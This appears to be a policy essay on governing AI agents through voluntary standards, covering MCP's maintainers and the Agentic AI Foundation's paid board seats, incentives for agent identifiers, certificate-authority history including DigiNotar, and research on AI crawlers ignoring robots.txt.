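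MCP shows how widely a voluntary protocol can be adopted. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched platforms for business agents within two weeks of one another. They use different chips and models and are subject to different data laws, but all three adopted MCP, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* (2026).

But governments try to influence standards that matter. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report on a leadership election at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards. One candidate came from Huawei, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted for that candidate. Mueller and Yoo suggest giving governments an open advisory role, like the one they have at ICANN, the body that manages internet names. They argue that interference would be worse if governments wrote the standards themselves,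 which seems right.

On 17 February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users, and that work smoothly with other systems. NIST also wants the initiative to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

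NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work, none of it binding. First, NIST looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on, and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it tries to remove obstacles to open protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work on their security. Third, it researches agent identity and how to test agents' security, partly so that consumers can compare products.

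This is close to the role that Mueller and Yoo want for government, which is to help while industry leads. It also has the weakness they worry about, because companies in other countries have less reason to trust a neutral protocol if its official sponsor wants it to secure American dominance. The initiative's listening sessions, planned to begin in April, were about barriers to adopting AI. That is a fair topic, but it is likely to attract more companies that want to sell or use agents than people whom agents have harmed.

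### Less discretion for the state

Binding rules give officials power over which agents may operate and what deployers must record. Chan and colleagues worried that a government might make a certified deployer log far more than necessary. The Clipper Chip is a precedent. It was a hardware standard that the US government promoted in the 1990s to guarantee police access to encrypted communications. A researcher soon found serious security flaws in it, which Mueller and Yoo cite as evidence that governments are bad at technical standards. The chip may be an even better argument for voluntary adoption. A mandatory version would have been much harder to get rid of, but adoption was voluntary, few companies used the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

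Mueller and Yoo would leave the state with jobs it does well. The US Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that claims to follow a standard but doesn't. Competition authorities could stop large firms from abusing a standards body. These jobs would also cost much less than supervising every company that uses AI.

But their plan keeps a good deal of state discretion in a less visible form. They rely on the threat of regulation to make companies adopt decent standards, and they advise governments to keep that threat credible. They compare this to what the legal scholar Tim Wu calls "agency threats", such as warning letters or speeches that hint at action. A formal rule has to go through public comment, and a company can challenge it in court, but a hint is hard to appeal. A state that governs by threats may therefore have more freedom than one that has to write its rules down. Wu's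 defence, which Mueller and Yoo cite, is that threats suit industries that are changing fast.

The rest of the discretion goes to whoever writes the standards. For agents, the most important example so far is MCP.

### How the Model Context Protocol changed hands

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. An airline that wants agents to use its service can run an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers, such as fare search and seat booking, and the information each one needs. The traveller's agent contains an MCP client, which reads the list and calls the tools. Without a shared protocol, each agent's developers would have to build a separate connection to every airline.

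Web Bot Auth identifies the sender of a request. MCP does a different job but still matters for oversight, because its specification and defaults determine what counts as a tool, which data an agent may send and receive, and under whose authorisation (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026, in *Agentic AI*). When the specification leaves a choice open, each company often makes it for itself. For example, authentication is optional in MCP, according to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*.

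The protocol spread quickly. Downloads of its software toolkits reached 97 million a month by December 2025, and downloads of the main toolkits were close to 500 million a month by September 2026, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”* (2026), a Japanese article on a new certificate in MCP skills. Automated systems download the same toolkit repeatedly, so the number of people using it is much smaller. ITmedia also reports that ChatGPT users' agents called MCP tools 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January, which is a better measure of actual use.

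On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), its Governing Board decides how to invest, set the budget, recruit members and take on new projects, while each project keeps full control of its technical direction. The announcement said that "little changes" for MCP.

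Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol project, two Lead Maintainers have the final say. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification and vote on changes to it. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April.

The voting group has eight members, including the two leads. Going by posts from the first four months of 2026, including Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), four work for Anthropic and the others work for Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. All five companies are founding members of the foundation at its highest membership level.

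Model Context Protocol maintainers hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved place. When the project adopted this rule, the maintainers said it was meant to prevent capture by any single organisation. An engineer who changes jobs keeps the seat, but the rule does not limit how many maintainers one company may employ. This isn't necessarily a problem, since Anthropic's engineers invented the protocol and know it best, and the leads have to explain their decisions in public. However, only the leads can propose a change to this structure. After at least five days for comments, the change needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects. The leads can remove Core Maintainers, which weakens the vote as a check on them.

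### Changing the protocol

Suppose a consumer association wants every booking tool to state, in a form agents can read, whether a ticket is refundable. It would have to submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

The association would first have to persuade the working group that covers the area to sponsor its proposal. It would also have to write a design document that records objections and alternatives, and build a working prototype. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant, though its author can revive it. Once the sponsor thinks the proposal is ready, the Core Maintainers review it at one of their fortnightly meetings. They judge it on the prototype, its benefit to the MCP ecosystem, community support, and its fit with the project's roadmap and design principles. They can accept it, reject it or send it back with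 comments, and the association can revise and resubmit a rejected proposal. Before an accepted change becomes final, someone has to write a test that checks whether software follows it.

This is impressive engineering practice. Proposals and the discussion of them are public, and requiring a prototype guards against the mistake ISO made in the 1980s. The process also favours people who can write software and have months to spend. The listed criteria do not include harm to users, and someone hurt by a final rule has no formal way to challenge it on that ground. They would have to start a new proposal and go back to the same Core Maintainers.

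### What a board seat costs

The foundation sells its memberships at different levels. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the prices:

| Level | Yearly price for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members, all places taken | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | May put forward a candidate for a shared seat |
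| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | No seat; may nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

The board's first chair was David Nalley of AWS. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, that reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone may watch its meetings. The board also set up seven working groups, on subjects including identity and trust, agentic commerce, and tracing what agents do. All members may join these groups, but Platinum and Gold members chair them.

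These groups may matter more for oversight than the board's control of the budget. They send the board proposals on how agents should prove their identity and how people should track an agent's actions. The board cannot rewrite MCP, but it can choose which new projects to take on, so it could bring a common identity system into the same organization.

People raised concerns about money almost at once. In December 2025, a participant on a W3C mailing list wrote that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that other standards bodies also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. This is a fair reply to a complaint about fees, but it does not address the objection that votes come with them. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer the foundation alone, which is true of the board.

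Paying members did not always find it easy to contribute either. Pineda wrote in *A Stronger Voice* (June 2026), on the foundation's own site, that the route from wanting to help to doing so had stayed "foggy".

The membership has since grown to 305 organisations, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October. One new Gold member is the Gates Foundation, whose adviser Matt Vasey has taken a seat on the Governing Board, according to AI Central. Having a charity on the board is an improvement, but this is one wealthy foundation that chose to join and plans to spend heavily on deploying agents in health, education and farming. A consumer group that joins free still has no vote.

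An industry body can also reserve board seats for different interest groups. AgenticAdvertising.org, which promotes a standard for agents that buy advertising, divides its 40 board seats equally among marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies. It reserves none for the people who will see the adverts. Its president told Marketing Brew (*Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption*) that he wanted to avoid "having a standard built by techies".

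### Four earlier kinds of agent

To study what happens when industry settles such questions, Gamba and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the histories of four older technologies that also promised to act for their users: ad blockers, the recommender systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, robo-advisers that invest people's savings, and spam filters. They worked from published research and chose cases that had developed differently. For each, they traced the main turning points and asked who could still challenge the rules afterwards.

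Ad blockers began with open rules. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy it and keep their own version. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google had helped found with advertising associations and publishers, published standards on unacceptable adverts. Consumer groups and the maintainers of the filter lists had no formal representation. Google's browser, Chrome, began enforcing those standards for all its users in 2019.

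That year Google also announced a redesigned interface for browser extensions that capped the number of filtering rules an ad blocker could use. Google cited security and speed, and developers still argue about how much blocking power the change removed. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works in full on Firefox, which kept the old interface.

Recommender systems never had an open period, because platforms held the data, ran the software and chose the goal from the start. When YouTube changed its goal from clicks to watch time around 2011, it could justify the change as a way to discourage misleading thumbnails. The change also increased advertising sales. European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but early audits found that they had done little to comply.

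Robo-advisers developed under financial regulation. A customer answers a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level and a portfolio. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that some questions did not affect the result, and that two platforms could give the same customer the same risk label but very different investments. European rules made the criteria public, and companies then exercised their discretion in how they worded questionnaires and which default funds they chose. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

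Spam filtering began with volunteers too. They kept blocklists of abusive addresses that any mail operator could use, and argued in public about who belonged on them. The lists sometimes blocked whole regions or internet providers. Around the mid-2000s, spammers began sending from huge networks of hijacked computers. Large email companies responded with software trained on messages from all their customers, which worked better than the lists. These companies do not tell senders why a message failed to arrive. Industry standards on spam come from a forum that admits only approved members and does not publish its proceedings.

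### Better inboxes, fewer ways to object

From these histories Gamba and colleagues derive three conditions under which people can go on challenging the rules together. Public observability means that outsiders can see enough to judge what the technology does without the company's help. Independent infrastructure means that they can put their own answer into practice on systems the company does not control. The last condition is governance with a formal way to challenge decisions. This is how they judge the four cases:

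| Technology | Public observability | Independent infrastructure | A way to challenge decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes, since anyone can see the adverts on a page | Yes on Firefox; lost in Chrome | Yes for the volunteer lists, but not for the industry standards that displaced them | Challenge survives on Firefox |
| Recommender systems | Never | Never | Never | Organised challenge never formed |
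| Robo-advisers | Only after regulation | Never | Yes, through regulators | Regulation reopened the question, and companies partly closed it again |
| Spam filters | Yes, until filters relied on private data | Yes, until open data was no longer enough | Yes, until a closed forum took over | Organised challenge collapsed |

The paper's main finding comes from the spam case. Inboxes improved substantially over the same period in which outsiders lost the ability to contest how filters work, so a good result for each user is poor evidence that users have kept any say. This would be easy to miss with agents, because a traveller whose agent finds cheap flights quickly and never gets blocked has no reason to ask who decided which airlines it can reach.

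The finding doesn't show that users had to give up their say in the rules to get cleaner inboxes. Gamba and colleagues leave that question open, and they offer ad blocking as a case that suggests otherwise, since uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more than Chrome's built-in filter. A sceptic could answer that volunteers could no longer keep up with spammers. That may be true, but better software can win for good technical reasons and still put the rules out of public reach.

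The paper acknowledges other limits. It examines whether users keep power but not whether that is always good, and a user with a powerful agent could plan an attack with it. This matters a lot for oversight, because criminals also want the freedom to run an agent that nobody else controls. The paper does not explain how to settle conflicts between users. Its cases come from the United States and Europe, and it describes how the parts of its theory interact without modelling the interactions formally. Its claims about agents are a forecast based on four histories, and a different choice of technologies might have produced different conditions.

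They are also slightly wrong about MCP. They write that anyone can comment on a proposal but that membership tier decides the outcome. Tier decides who sits on the Governing Board, but the Core Maintainers decide on proposals, and two Anthropic employees can veto their decisions. The authors are right that users have no formal standing, but control of the specification is narrower than they suggest, and a seat on the board would not fix that.

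### Do industry standards disperse power?

Voluntary standards spread power over agents among companies. Anthropic owned MCP until December 2025. Now eight companies have guaranteed seats on the board of the foundation that houses it, alongside representatives of other members. Engineers from four of Anthropic's competitors vote on its text, and Chinese firms build on it without asking permission. No government could shut an agent out by refusing to approve its use of the protocol, which is an advantage over a national licensing office for agents.

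Dispersal beyond the industry is harder to find. Mueller and Yoo argue that the success of private standards depends on open, balanced bodies with rules that stop one group from dominating. The foundation is open in that its technical discussions are public and anyone can submit a proposal, but it is not balanced. Public-interest groups get no vote unless they pay, and the protocol's rules reserve no place for them. Other bodies have at least committed to putting users first. Gamba and colleagues point to the Internet Architecture Board, which directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict, and to a W3C principle that ranks users above the people who write web pages and build browsers.

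Binding law would not necessarily work better. In the robo-adviser case, companies used defaults to regain what they had lost through regulation, and the American proposal failed when industry opposed it. But in these cases regulation gave outsiders the right to comment, sue and ask for a revision, which private forums had not. A private body could grant similar rights, but it is not required to.

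Mueller and Yoo would probably answer that unhappy participants can leave, as Berners-Lee did. That works best while several standards are still competing. Major AI companies had all adopted MCP within about a year of its release, and the foundation now also looks after A2A, Google's protocol for agents that delegate work to one another. MCP has an open licence, so a consumer group could copy it and add its rule on refundable tickets. But nobody could buy tickets through the changed version until an airline supported it, whereas a person who changes a copy of EasyList can use it at once in her own browser without anyone else's agreement. The group could instead run its own server on standard MCP, but most agents run on their providers' systems, and the provider decides which servers a traveller's agent may call.

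## What makes companies follow a standard that no law requires

MCP spread because its adopters benefited immediately. Agent identifiers need another incentive, which can come from services that refuse unidentified agents, customers and insurers that ask for the standard, or courts that consider whether the deployer took reasonable care.

### Compatibility

Where compatibility applies, it is probably the strongest pressure to follow a standard, because a company that ignores a shared format loses business immediately. An airline that built its booking tools on its own protocol would get no bookings from agents that use MCP, even if nobody inspected or punished it.

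Standards that mostly protect other people spread far more slowly. The internet's naming system turns a name such as airline.example into the numerical address of a computer, and an attacker who fakes the answer can send visitors to a false site. DNSSEC, a remedy that engineers finished in 2005, lets the owner of a name sign the answers. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (2026), by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller (not the Mueller of Mueller and Yoo), cites a 2025 count of 209 million domain names, of which owners had signed only 4.7%. Mueller blames cost and complexity. Those must be part of the explanation, but an unsigned name still works for visitors, so its owner has little reason to sign it.

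Among generic domain endings such as .com and .bank, 96% use DNSSEC. ICANN, which licenses those endings, has required it for every new one since 2014.

Records of what agents do look more like DNSSEC than like MCP. *Notarized Agents* (2026) presents a scheme called Sello, in which the service that an agent contacts issues a receipt for the agent's action. If that service were an airline, it would do the work of issuing receipts, while investigators and travellers would get most of the benefit. The paper concedes that services have no inherent incentive to join and that adoption in 2026 is zero.

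### Refusal of service

A service that turns away unidentified agents gives deployers a direct reason to identify theirs. Services have their own reasons to turn such agents away. For example, an airline that sells a ticket to an anonymous agent has nobody to pursue if the card turns out to be stolen.

It is hard to tell an unsigned agent from a human customer. In 2025, Chan and colleagues asked how services could enforce identifiers and suggested giving agents a separate channel. An airline could then require an identifier on that channel and leave its ordinary website unchanged, though agents could still pose as human customers on the website.

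In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that agents act through human-owned companies listed in a public registry. They expect considerable demand for this even without a law, because lenders and suppliers want to know that somebody can pay if a deal goes wrong. But they give four reasons why that demand will fall short.

Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never choose to deal with an agent, so they have no chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. Some people who deal with agents, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Others, perhaps the largest group, have more ordinary reasons not to check. Checking credentials costs money and drives away customers, which matters to an airline with unsold seats, for example, and a company that never asked is hard to blame for what it didn't know.

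Arbel and his co-authors conclude that the law should eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. Their argument is weaker for expensive transactions, where the seller bears the loss from fraud and will want to check anyway.

### Customers and insurers

A business that buys agents can make demands that a traveller cannot. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), buyers increasingly ask for MCP when they invite suppliers to bid, because they don't want to depend on one supplier. The article also advises buyers to include in their contracts the right to inspect an agent's logs and a deadline for cutting off its access.

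National Law Review's best evidence is the history of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Within 18 months the framework had appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing requirements, and agencies now ask contractors to show in their bids that they follow it. National Law Review expects the same for NIST's work on agents. However, it publishes commentary for lawyers and their clients, who are an audience for this kind of warning, and it gives no figures on how many buyers insist on any standard.

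Purchasing rules probably work well on companies that sell to governments and large businesses, but they affect consumer agents only if a supplier builds one product for everybody. Buyers also ask for what protects them. A bank wants logs it can read and a way to switch the agent off, but has less reason to care whether the agent identifies itself to an airline. Many buyers don't check much. In a survey that National Law Review cites, only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents go live with full security approval.

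Insurance could extend this pressure to smaller companies. An insurer can charge a deployer more for liability cover, or refuse it, if the deployer keeps no logs. Cyber insurers already ask applicants about their login security. Unlike a court, an insurer asks its questions before anything has gone wrong.

Insurance may push companies to follow standards for agents, but there is little evidence yet that it does. Insurers need a history of claims to learn which precautions reduce losses, and agents are too new to have produced much of one. Insurers also care only about losses they would have to cover. If nobody can trace a harmful agent to its deployer, the deployer never faces a claim, so its insurer has no reason to want the agent to carry an identifier. Companies are more likely to adopt logs, because a deployer that has to defend itself will want them.

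### Reasonable care in court

Someone harmed by an agent can sue for negligence, and the court will ask whether the company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. A published standard gives the injured person's lawyer something concrete to compare the company with. National Law Review predicts that lawyers will cite NIST's guidance on agents in this way, and adds that the US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is looking for consensus standards to help define reasonable care in federal cases. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) also says that voluntary standards serve as reference points for courts and regulators long before they become formal requirements. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in this being true, but the point is widely accepted in American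 law.

A standard is only evidence of reasonable care. A company that follows one can still be found negligent, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did without them. A company that ignores a standard is not automatically negligent either. If hardly any deployers sign their agents' requests, one that doesn't can argue that it is acting as a reasonable company would. The threat of lawsuits therefore becomes a stronger reason to follow a standard as the standard spreads, but does little to get one started.

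The threat of lawsuits also affects companies unevenly. A lawsuit requires a victim with a loss worth suing over and a defendant whom the victim can find. A traveller who loses €212 will probably not go to court. Deployers that hide are the hardest to sue, because an agent without an identifier is hard to trace. The threat works best on large, well-known deployers, which also risk action by consumer protection agencies if they promise to follow a standard and don't.

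### Lower liability for those who comply

Governments can replace this threat with a reward by reducing the liability of users whose own agents comply, as Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. This would give an incentive to people who have no deployer to handle compliance for them, and services would not have to refuse anyone.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116-321* (2021), a health law from January 2021, requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether a company had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften a settlement. A company can choose practices from NIST's standards or from other programmes that the government recognises, and the department may not raise a fine because a company chose none of them. Chan and colleagues cite the law as a precedent and describe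 it as a reward for removing identities from data, but its text concerns cybersecurity.

The health law would be easy to adapt to agents, so that a deployer could get a smaller fine by showing that its agents had signed their requests and that it had kept logs for a year. But the law reduces penalties that already exist under HIPAA's binding security rule. Most deployers of agents face no comparable rule, so there are few penalties to reduce.

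Their other precedent, the shield from private lawsuits in the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, would have gone further. Reducing a fine deprives the public of some revenue, but blocking a private lawsuit leaves the injured person to bear the loss, which is greatest if the standard is weak. The federal government has not taken up the idea for advanced AI. BBB National Programs points out that the 2026 executive order on advanced AI contains no safe harbour, meaning no promise of legal protection for companies that take part.

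### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these pressures combine. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented.

A deployer can either identify its agents or hide them. Let V be the value of access to all services, s the share of services that refuse unidentified agents, and b the share that block agents that identify themselves. Complying costs c. A deployer that hides its agents is caught with probability p and then loses L, so its expected loss is pL.

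A deployer that complies gets (1 − b)V − c. A deployer that hides gets (1 − s)V − pL. Complying pays when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

```
(s − b)V + pL > c
```

Set V = 100, b = 0.2, c = 1 and pL = 2. The table gives the result for different services.

| Case | Complying is worth | Hiding is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of services refuse unidentified agents (s = 0.05) | 79 | 93 | Hide |
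| 40% refuse them (s = 0.4) | 79 | 58 | Comply |
| 40% refuse them, but detect only two in five hidden agents | 79 | 82 | Hide |
| 5% refuse them, and no service blocks identified agents (b = 0) | 99 | 93 | Comply |

The tipping point is s = 0.19. Making compliance free would lower it only to 0.18, and a reduction in liability worth 5 to the deployer would lower it to 0.14. It changes much more when services stop blocking honest agents, as the last row shows.

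The formula also implies that a blanket ban does not encourage the use of identifiers, because an airline that kept out every agent would count in both s and b, and the two would cancel. In practice, airlines can more easily block agents that identify themselves, so a ban like United's makes hiding more attractive.

The model assumes that all services are equally valuable, that a deployer cannot replace one that refuses it, and that the deployer cares only about its expected gain. Except in the third row, it also assumes that services detect every hidden agent. Relaxing these assumptions could change the answer in either direction. An agent that can buy the same ticket elsewhere loses little from a refusal, and a deployer worried about its reputation may comply even when doing so lowers its expected gain.

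Its most doubtful assumption is that s stays fixed. If few agents carry identifiers, an airline that refused the rest would lose nearly all its business from agents, so it keeps accepting them, and deployers have no reason to start using identifiers. Once most agents carry identifiers, the airline loses little business by refusing the others. Either situation can last, so low adoption is weak evidence of whether people would like the standard if everyone used it.

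### How the web identifies its sites

The web has already solved a version of this problem, though its system identifies websites to visitors instead of visitors to websites. When a browser opens a bank's site, it has to verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A certifier, called a certificate authority, checks who controls the site's address and signs a digital certificate that ties the address to the key. Each browser relies on a list of trusted certifiers and warns the visitor if a certificate doesn't lead back to one of them.

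Many people expected governments to run this system. Utah passed a law in 1995 that put a state agency at the top of the hierarchy, and nearly a dozen other US states considered similar bills. But commercial certifiers found that they could manage their risks with ordinary contracts. In September 1995, Netscape released a version of its browser with a built-in list of certifiers. Milton Mueller argues that browser makers have been the real authorities ever since.

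Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, studied how the industry governs certificates, using meeting records, ballots and ten interviews. One interviewee said that certifiers worked without rules for the first ten years. In 2005 a large certifier, Comodo, called the meeting that led to the CA/Browser Forum. Its motive was partly commercial. One participant recalled that the meeting's purpose was to eliminate the cheapest certificates, which were undercutting established firms.

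The CA/Browser Forum still has "no corporate or association status", according to its *Bylaws*. In 2023 its voting members were 55 certifiers and 11 browser makers. Websites and their visitors have no vote. A rule needs the votes of two-thirds of the certifiers and a majority of the browser makers.

However, the browser makers can act without a vote. In 2019 Google proposed that certificates should expire sooner, which limits the damage from a stolen key but makes more work for websites. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but only 35% of the certifiers did, so it failed. Apple announced a 13-month limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Certifiers had to comply because websites need certificates that browsers accept.

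### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certifier whose customers included the Dutch government. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found traces from as early as 17 June, so the attack had gone unnoticed for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. Fox-IT's final report, as SecurityWeek summarised it, found that the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and altered the logs.

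DigiNotar found and cancelled some of the false certificates in July, but it missed one for Google and didn't warn the browser makers. Browsers often check with the certifier whether a certificate is still valid, and those checks left a record. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that from 4 August until DigiNotar cancelled the Google certificate on 29 August, checks on it came from 300,000 different network addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could pose as Google to people whose traffic they could intercept, and read their email.

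The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of one another. In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, called the removal "not a temporary suspension" and gave DigiNotar's silence as one reason. One of the false certificates had been for Mozilla's own site. By 9 September, Microsoft had removed DigiNotar from the trust list that Windows uses, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

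The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt certificates that DigiNotar had issued through a separate process for government services. Mozilla agreed at first. According to Mozilla's account, quoted on the software site Launchpad, the government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew the request. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

The removal required no action by a court or regulator, and it was about as severe a punishment as a company can suffer. But it had gaps. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) traces one to another certifier, Entrust, which had vouched for DigiNotar's main certificate in 2007. Software that still trusted Entrust could have gone on accepting DigiNotar's certificates until August 2013 unless it blocked them separately.

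Certification had done little to prevent the failure. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certifiers. This should worry anyone designing a certificate for AI agents, because an annual audit can confirm that a company has the right procedures, but a month-long intrusion can begin and end between two audits.

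DigiNotar was also easy to remove because it was small. Symantec accounted for over 30% of valid certificates in 2015. When Google decided in 2017 to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, it phased out the old ones over several versions of its browser, because cutting them off at once would have broken too many websites. A certifier that vouched for a third of all AI agents would have the same protection.

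The scandal led to stricter rules. The forum's first general requirements for certificates took effect in July 2012. In 2013 Google engineers proposed public logs of every certificate so that website owners could spot false ones, and Google and Apple later required certifiers to use them. The share of new certificates with errors fell from more than 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017, according to a study that Grindal and colleagues cite. They attribute the drop to the industry's collective action. Automation also contributed, since the three largest certifiers in that study issued 80% of the certificates with almost no mistakes.

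### Let's Encrypt

Refusal made certifiers comply, but many websites still had no certificate. Getting one cost money and took work, and small sites with nothing to sell had little reason to get one. In 2012 two Mozilla employees began a project with people from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Their non-profit certifier, Let's Encrypt, opened in 2015. Its certificates are free, and its software automatically proves that the applicant controls the web address, installs the certificate and renews it.

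A new certifier normally has to wait for browsers to add it to their lists. Let's Encrypt avoided the delay because an established certifier, IdenTrust, vouched for it. The same practice had earlier left a gap when browsers removed DigiNotar from their lists.

In a random sample of a million web pages drawn in January 2023, Grindal and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt had issued 61% of the certificates on the 487,476 pages that returned one. Encryption had become normal over the previous decade. By Google's measurements, the encrypted share of traffic to its own services rose from 48% in December 2013 to 95% in July 2023. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 27% in October 2013 to 79%. Let's Encrypt contributed to this rise, but so did Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance and a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

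Chan and colleagues name Let's Encrypt as an inspiration for agent identifiers. They imagine free, open-source software that lets people add an identifier to an agent they run themselves, with independent bodies to certify it. In the model, free identifiers would matter more to a hobbyist than to the large deployer above, for whom a cost of 1 was trivial. Suppose access is worth 5 to the hobbyist, who has no lawsuit to fear, and that 30% of services refuse unidentified agents while 20% block identified ones. If an identifier costs 1, complying is worth 3 and hiding is worth 3.5, so the hobbyist hides. If it is free, complying is worth 4, so the hobbyist signs up.

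Browser makers were also unusually good enforcers. Grindal and colleagues argue that they had nothing to gain from excluding a certifier unfairly, because they don't compete with certifiers. This is still broadly right, although Google now issues certificates too. An airline deciding which agents to admit has more to gain from unfair exclusion, because some agents will compare its fares with a rival's.

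Another advantage websites had over agents was that no browser ever blocked a site for having a certificate. In the model, b was therefore zero, and a site that got a certificate risked only the cost of getting it. An agent that identifies itself today may succeed only in making itself easier to block.

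## Why some agents and crawlers do not comply

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in Comet's user-agent string, so Amazon had no easy way to tell the Assistant from a human customer and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

Fear of being blocked is only one reason for breaking a voluntary rule. A thief who uses an agent to test stolen cards doesn't want anyone to trace it. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a laptop has no deployer to sign its requests. Other agents break a site's rules because nobody built them to check the rules, or because checking costs money. An airline may not be able to tell these cases apart in its server records, but they need different remedies. For example, a legal duty to identify agents might change what Perplexity does but would not stop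 the thief.

### A request, and no lock

Since 1994 websites have used a voluntary rule, robots.txt, to tell bots which pages to avoid. An airline might write this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /book/
```

The asterisk stands for every bot the file does not name. ChatGPT-User is the bot that fetches a page when someone using ChatGPT needs it. Because the file names that bot separately, only the second rule applies to it, so it may still visit the account pages, which the airline probably didn't intend.

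The airline's server will still send the booking page to ChatGPT-User if the bot requests it. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), the formal version of the standard, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization".

A robots.txt file is harder to write well than it looks. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 of these files from a list of the million most popular web domains. About 7% named at least one of 18 bots the researchers linked to language models. In 5,880 cases, a site gave conflicting instructions to an AI company's own crawler and to CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. If a site blocks the company's crawler but allows CCBot, its pages may still end up in the training data. Some models could reproduce sentences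 almost word for word from news sites that disallowed AI bots, though this does not show which crawler had collected them.

Other site owners don't set up a robots.txt file at all. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists didn't know enough about them or had no control over the file on their own site. Blocking crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

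### How often AI bots keep to the file

Cui and colleagues tested compliance directly on a small scale. They chose five websites that publish unique, constantly changing information and disallow AI bots, and found that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot had fetched content from them. They then set up their own web server, where ChatGPT-User opened pages that robots.txt disallowed, although OpenAI's documentation said at the time that the bot honoured the file. These tests show that violations happen, but not how common they are.

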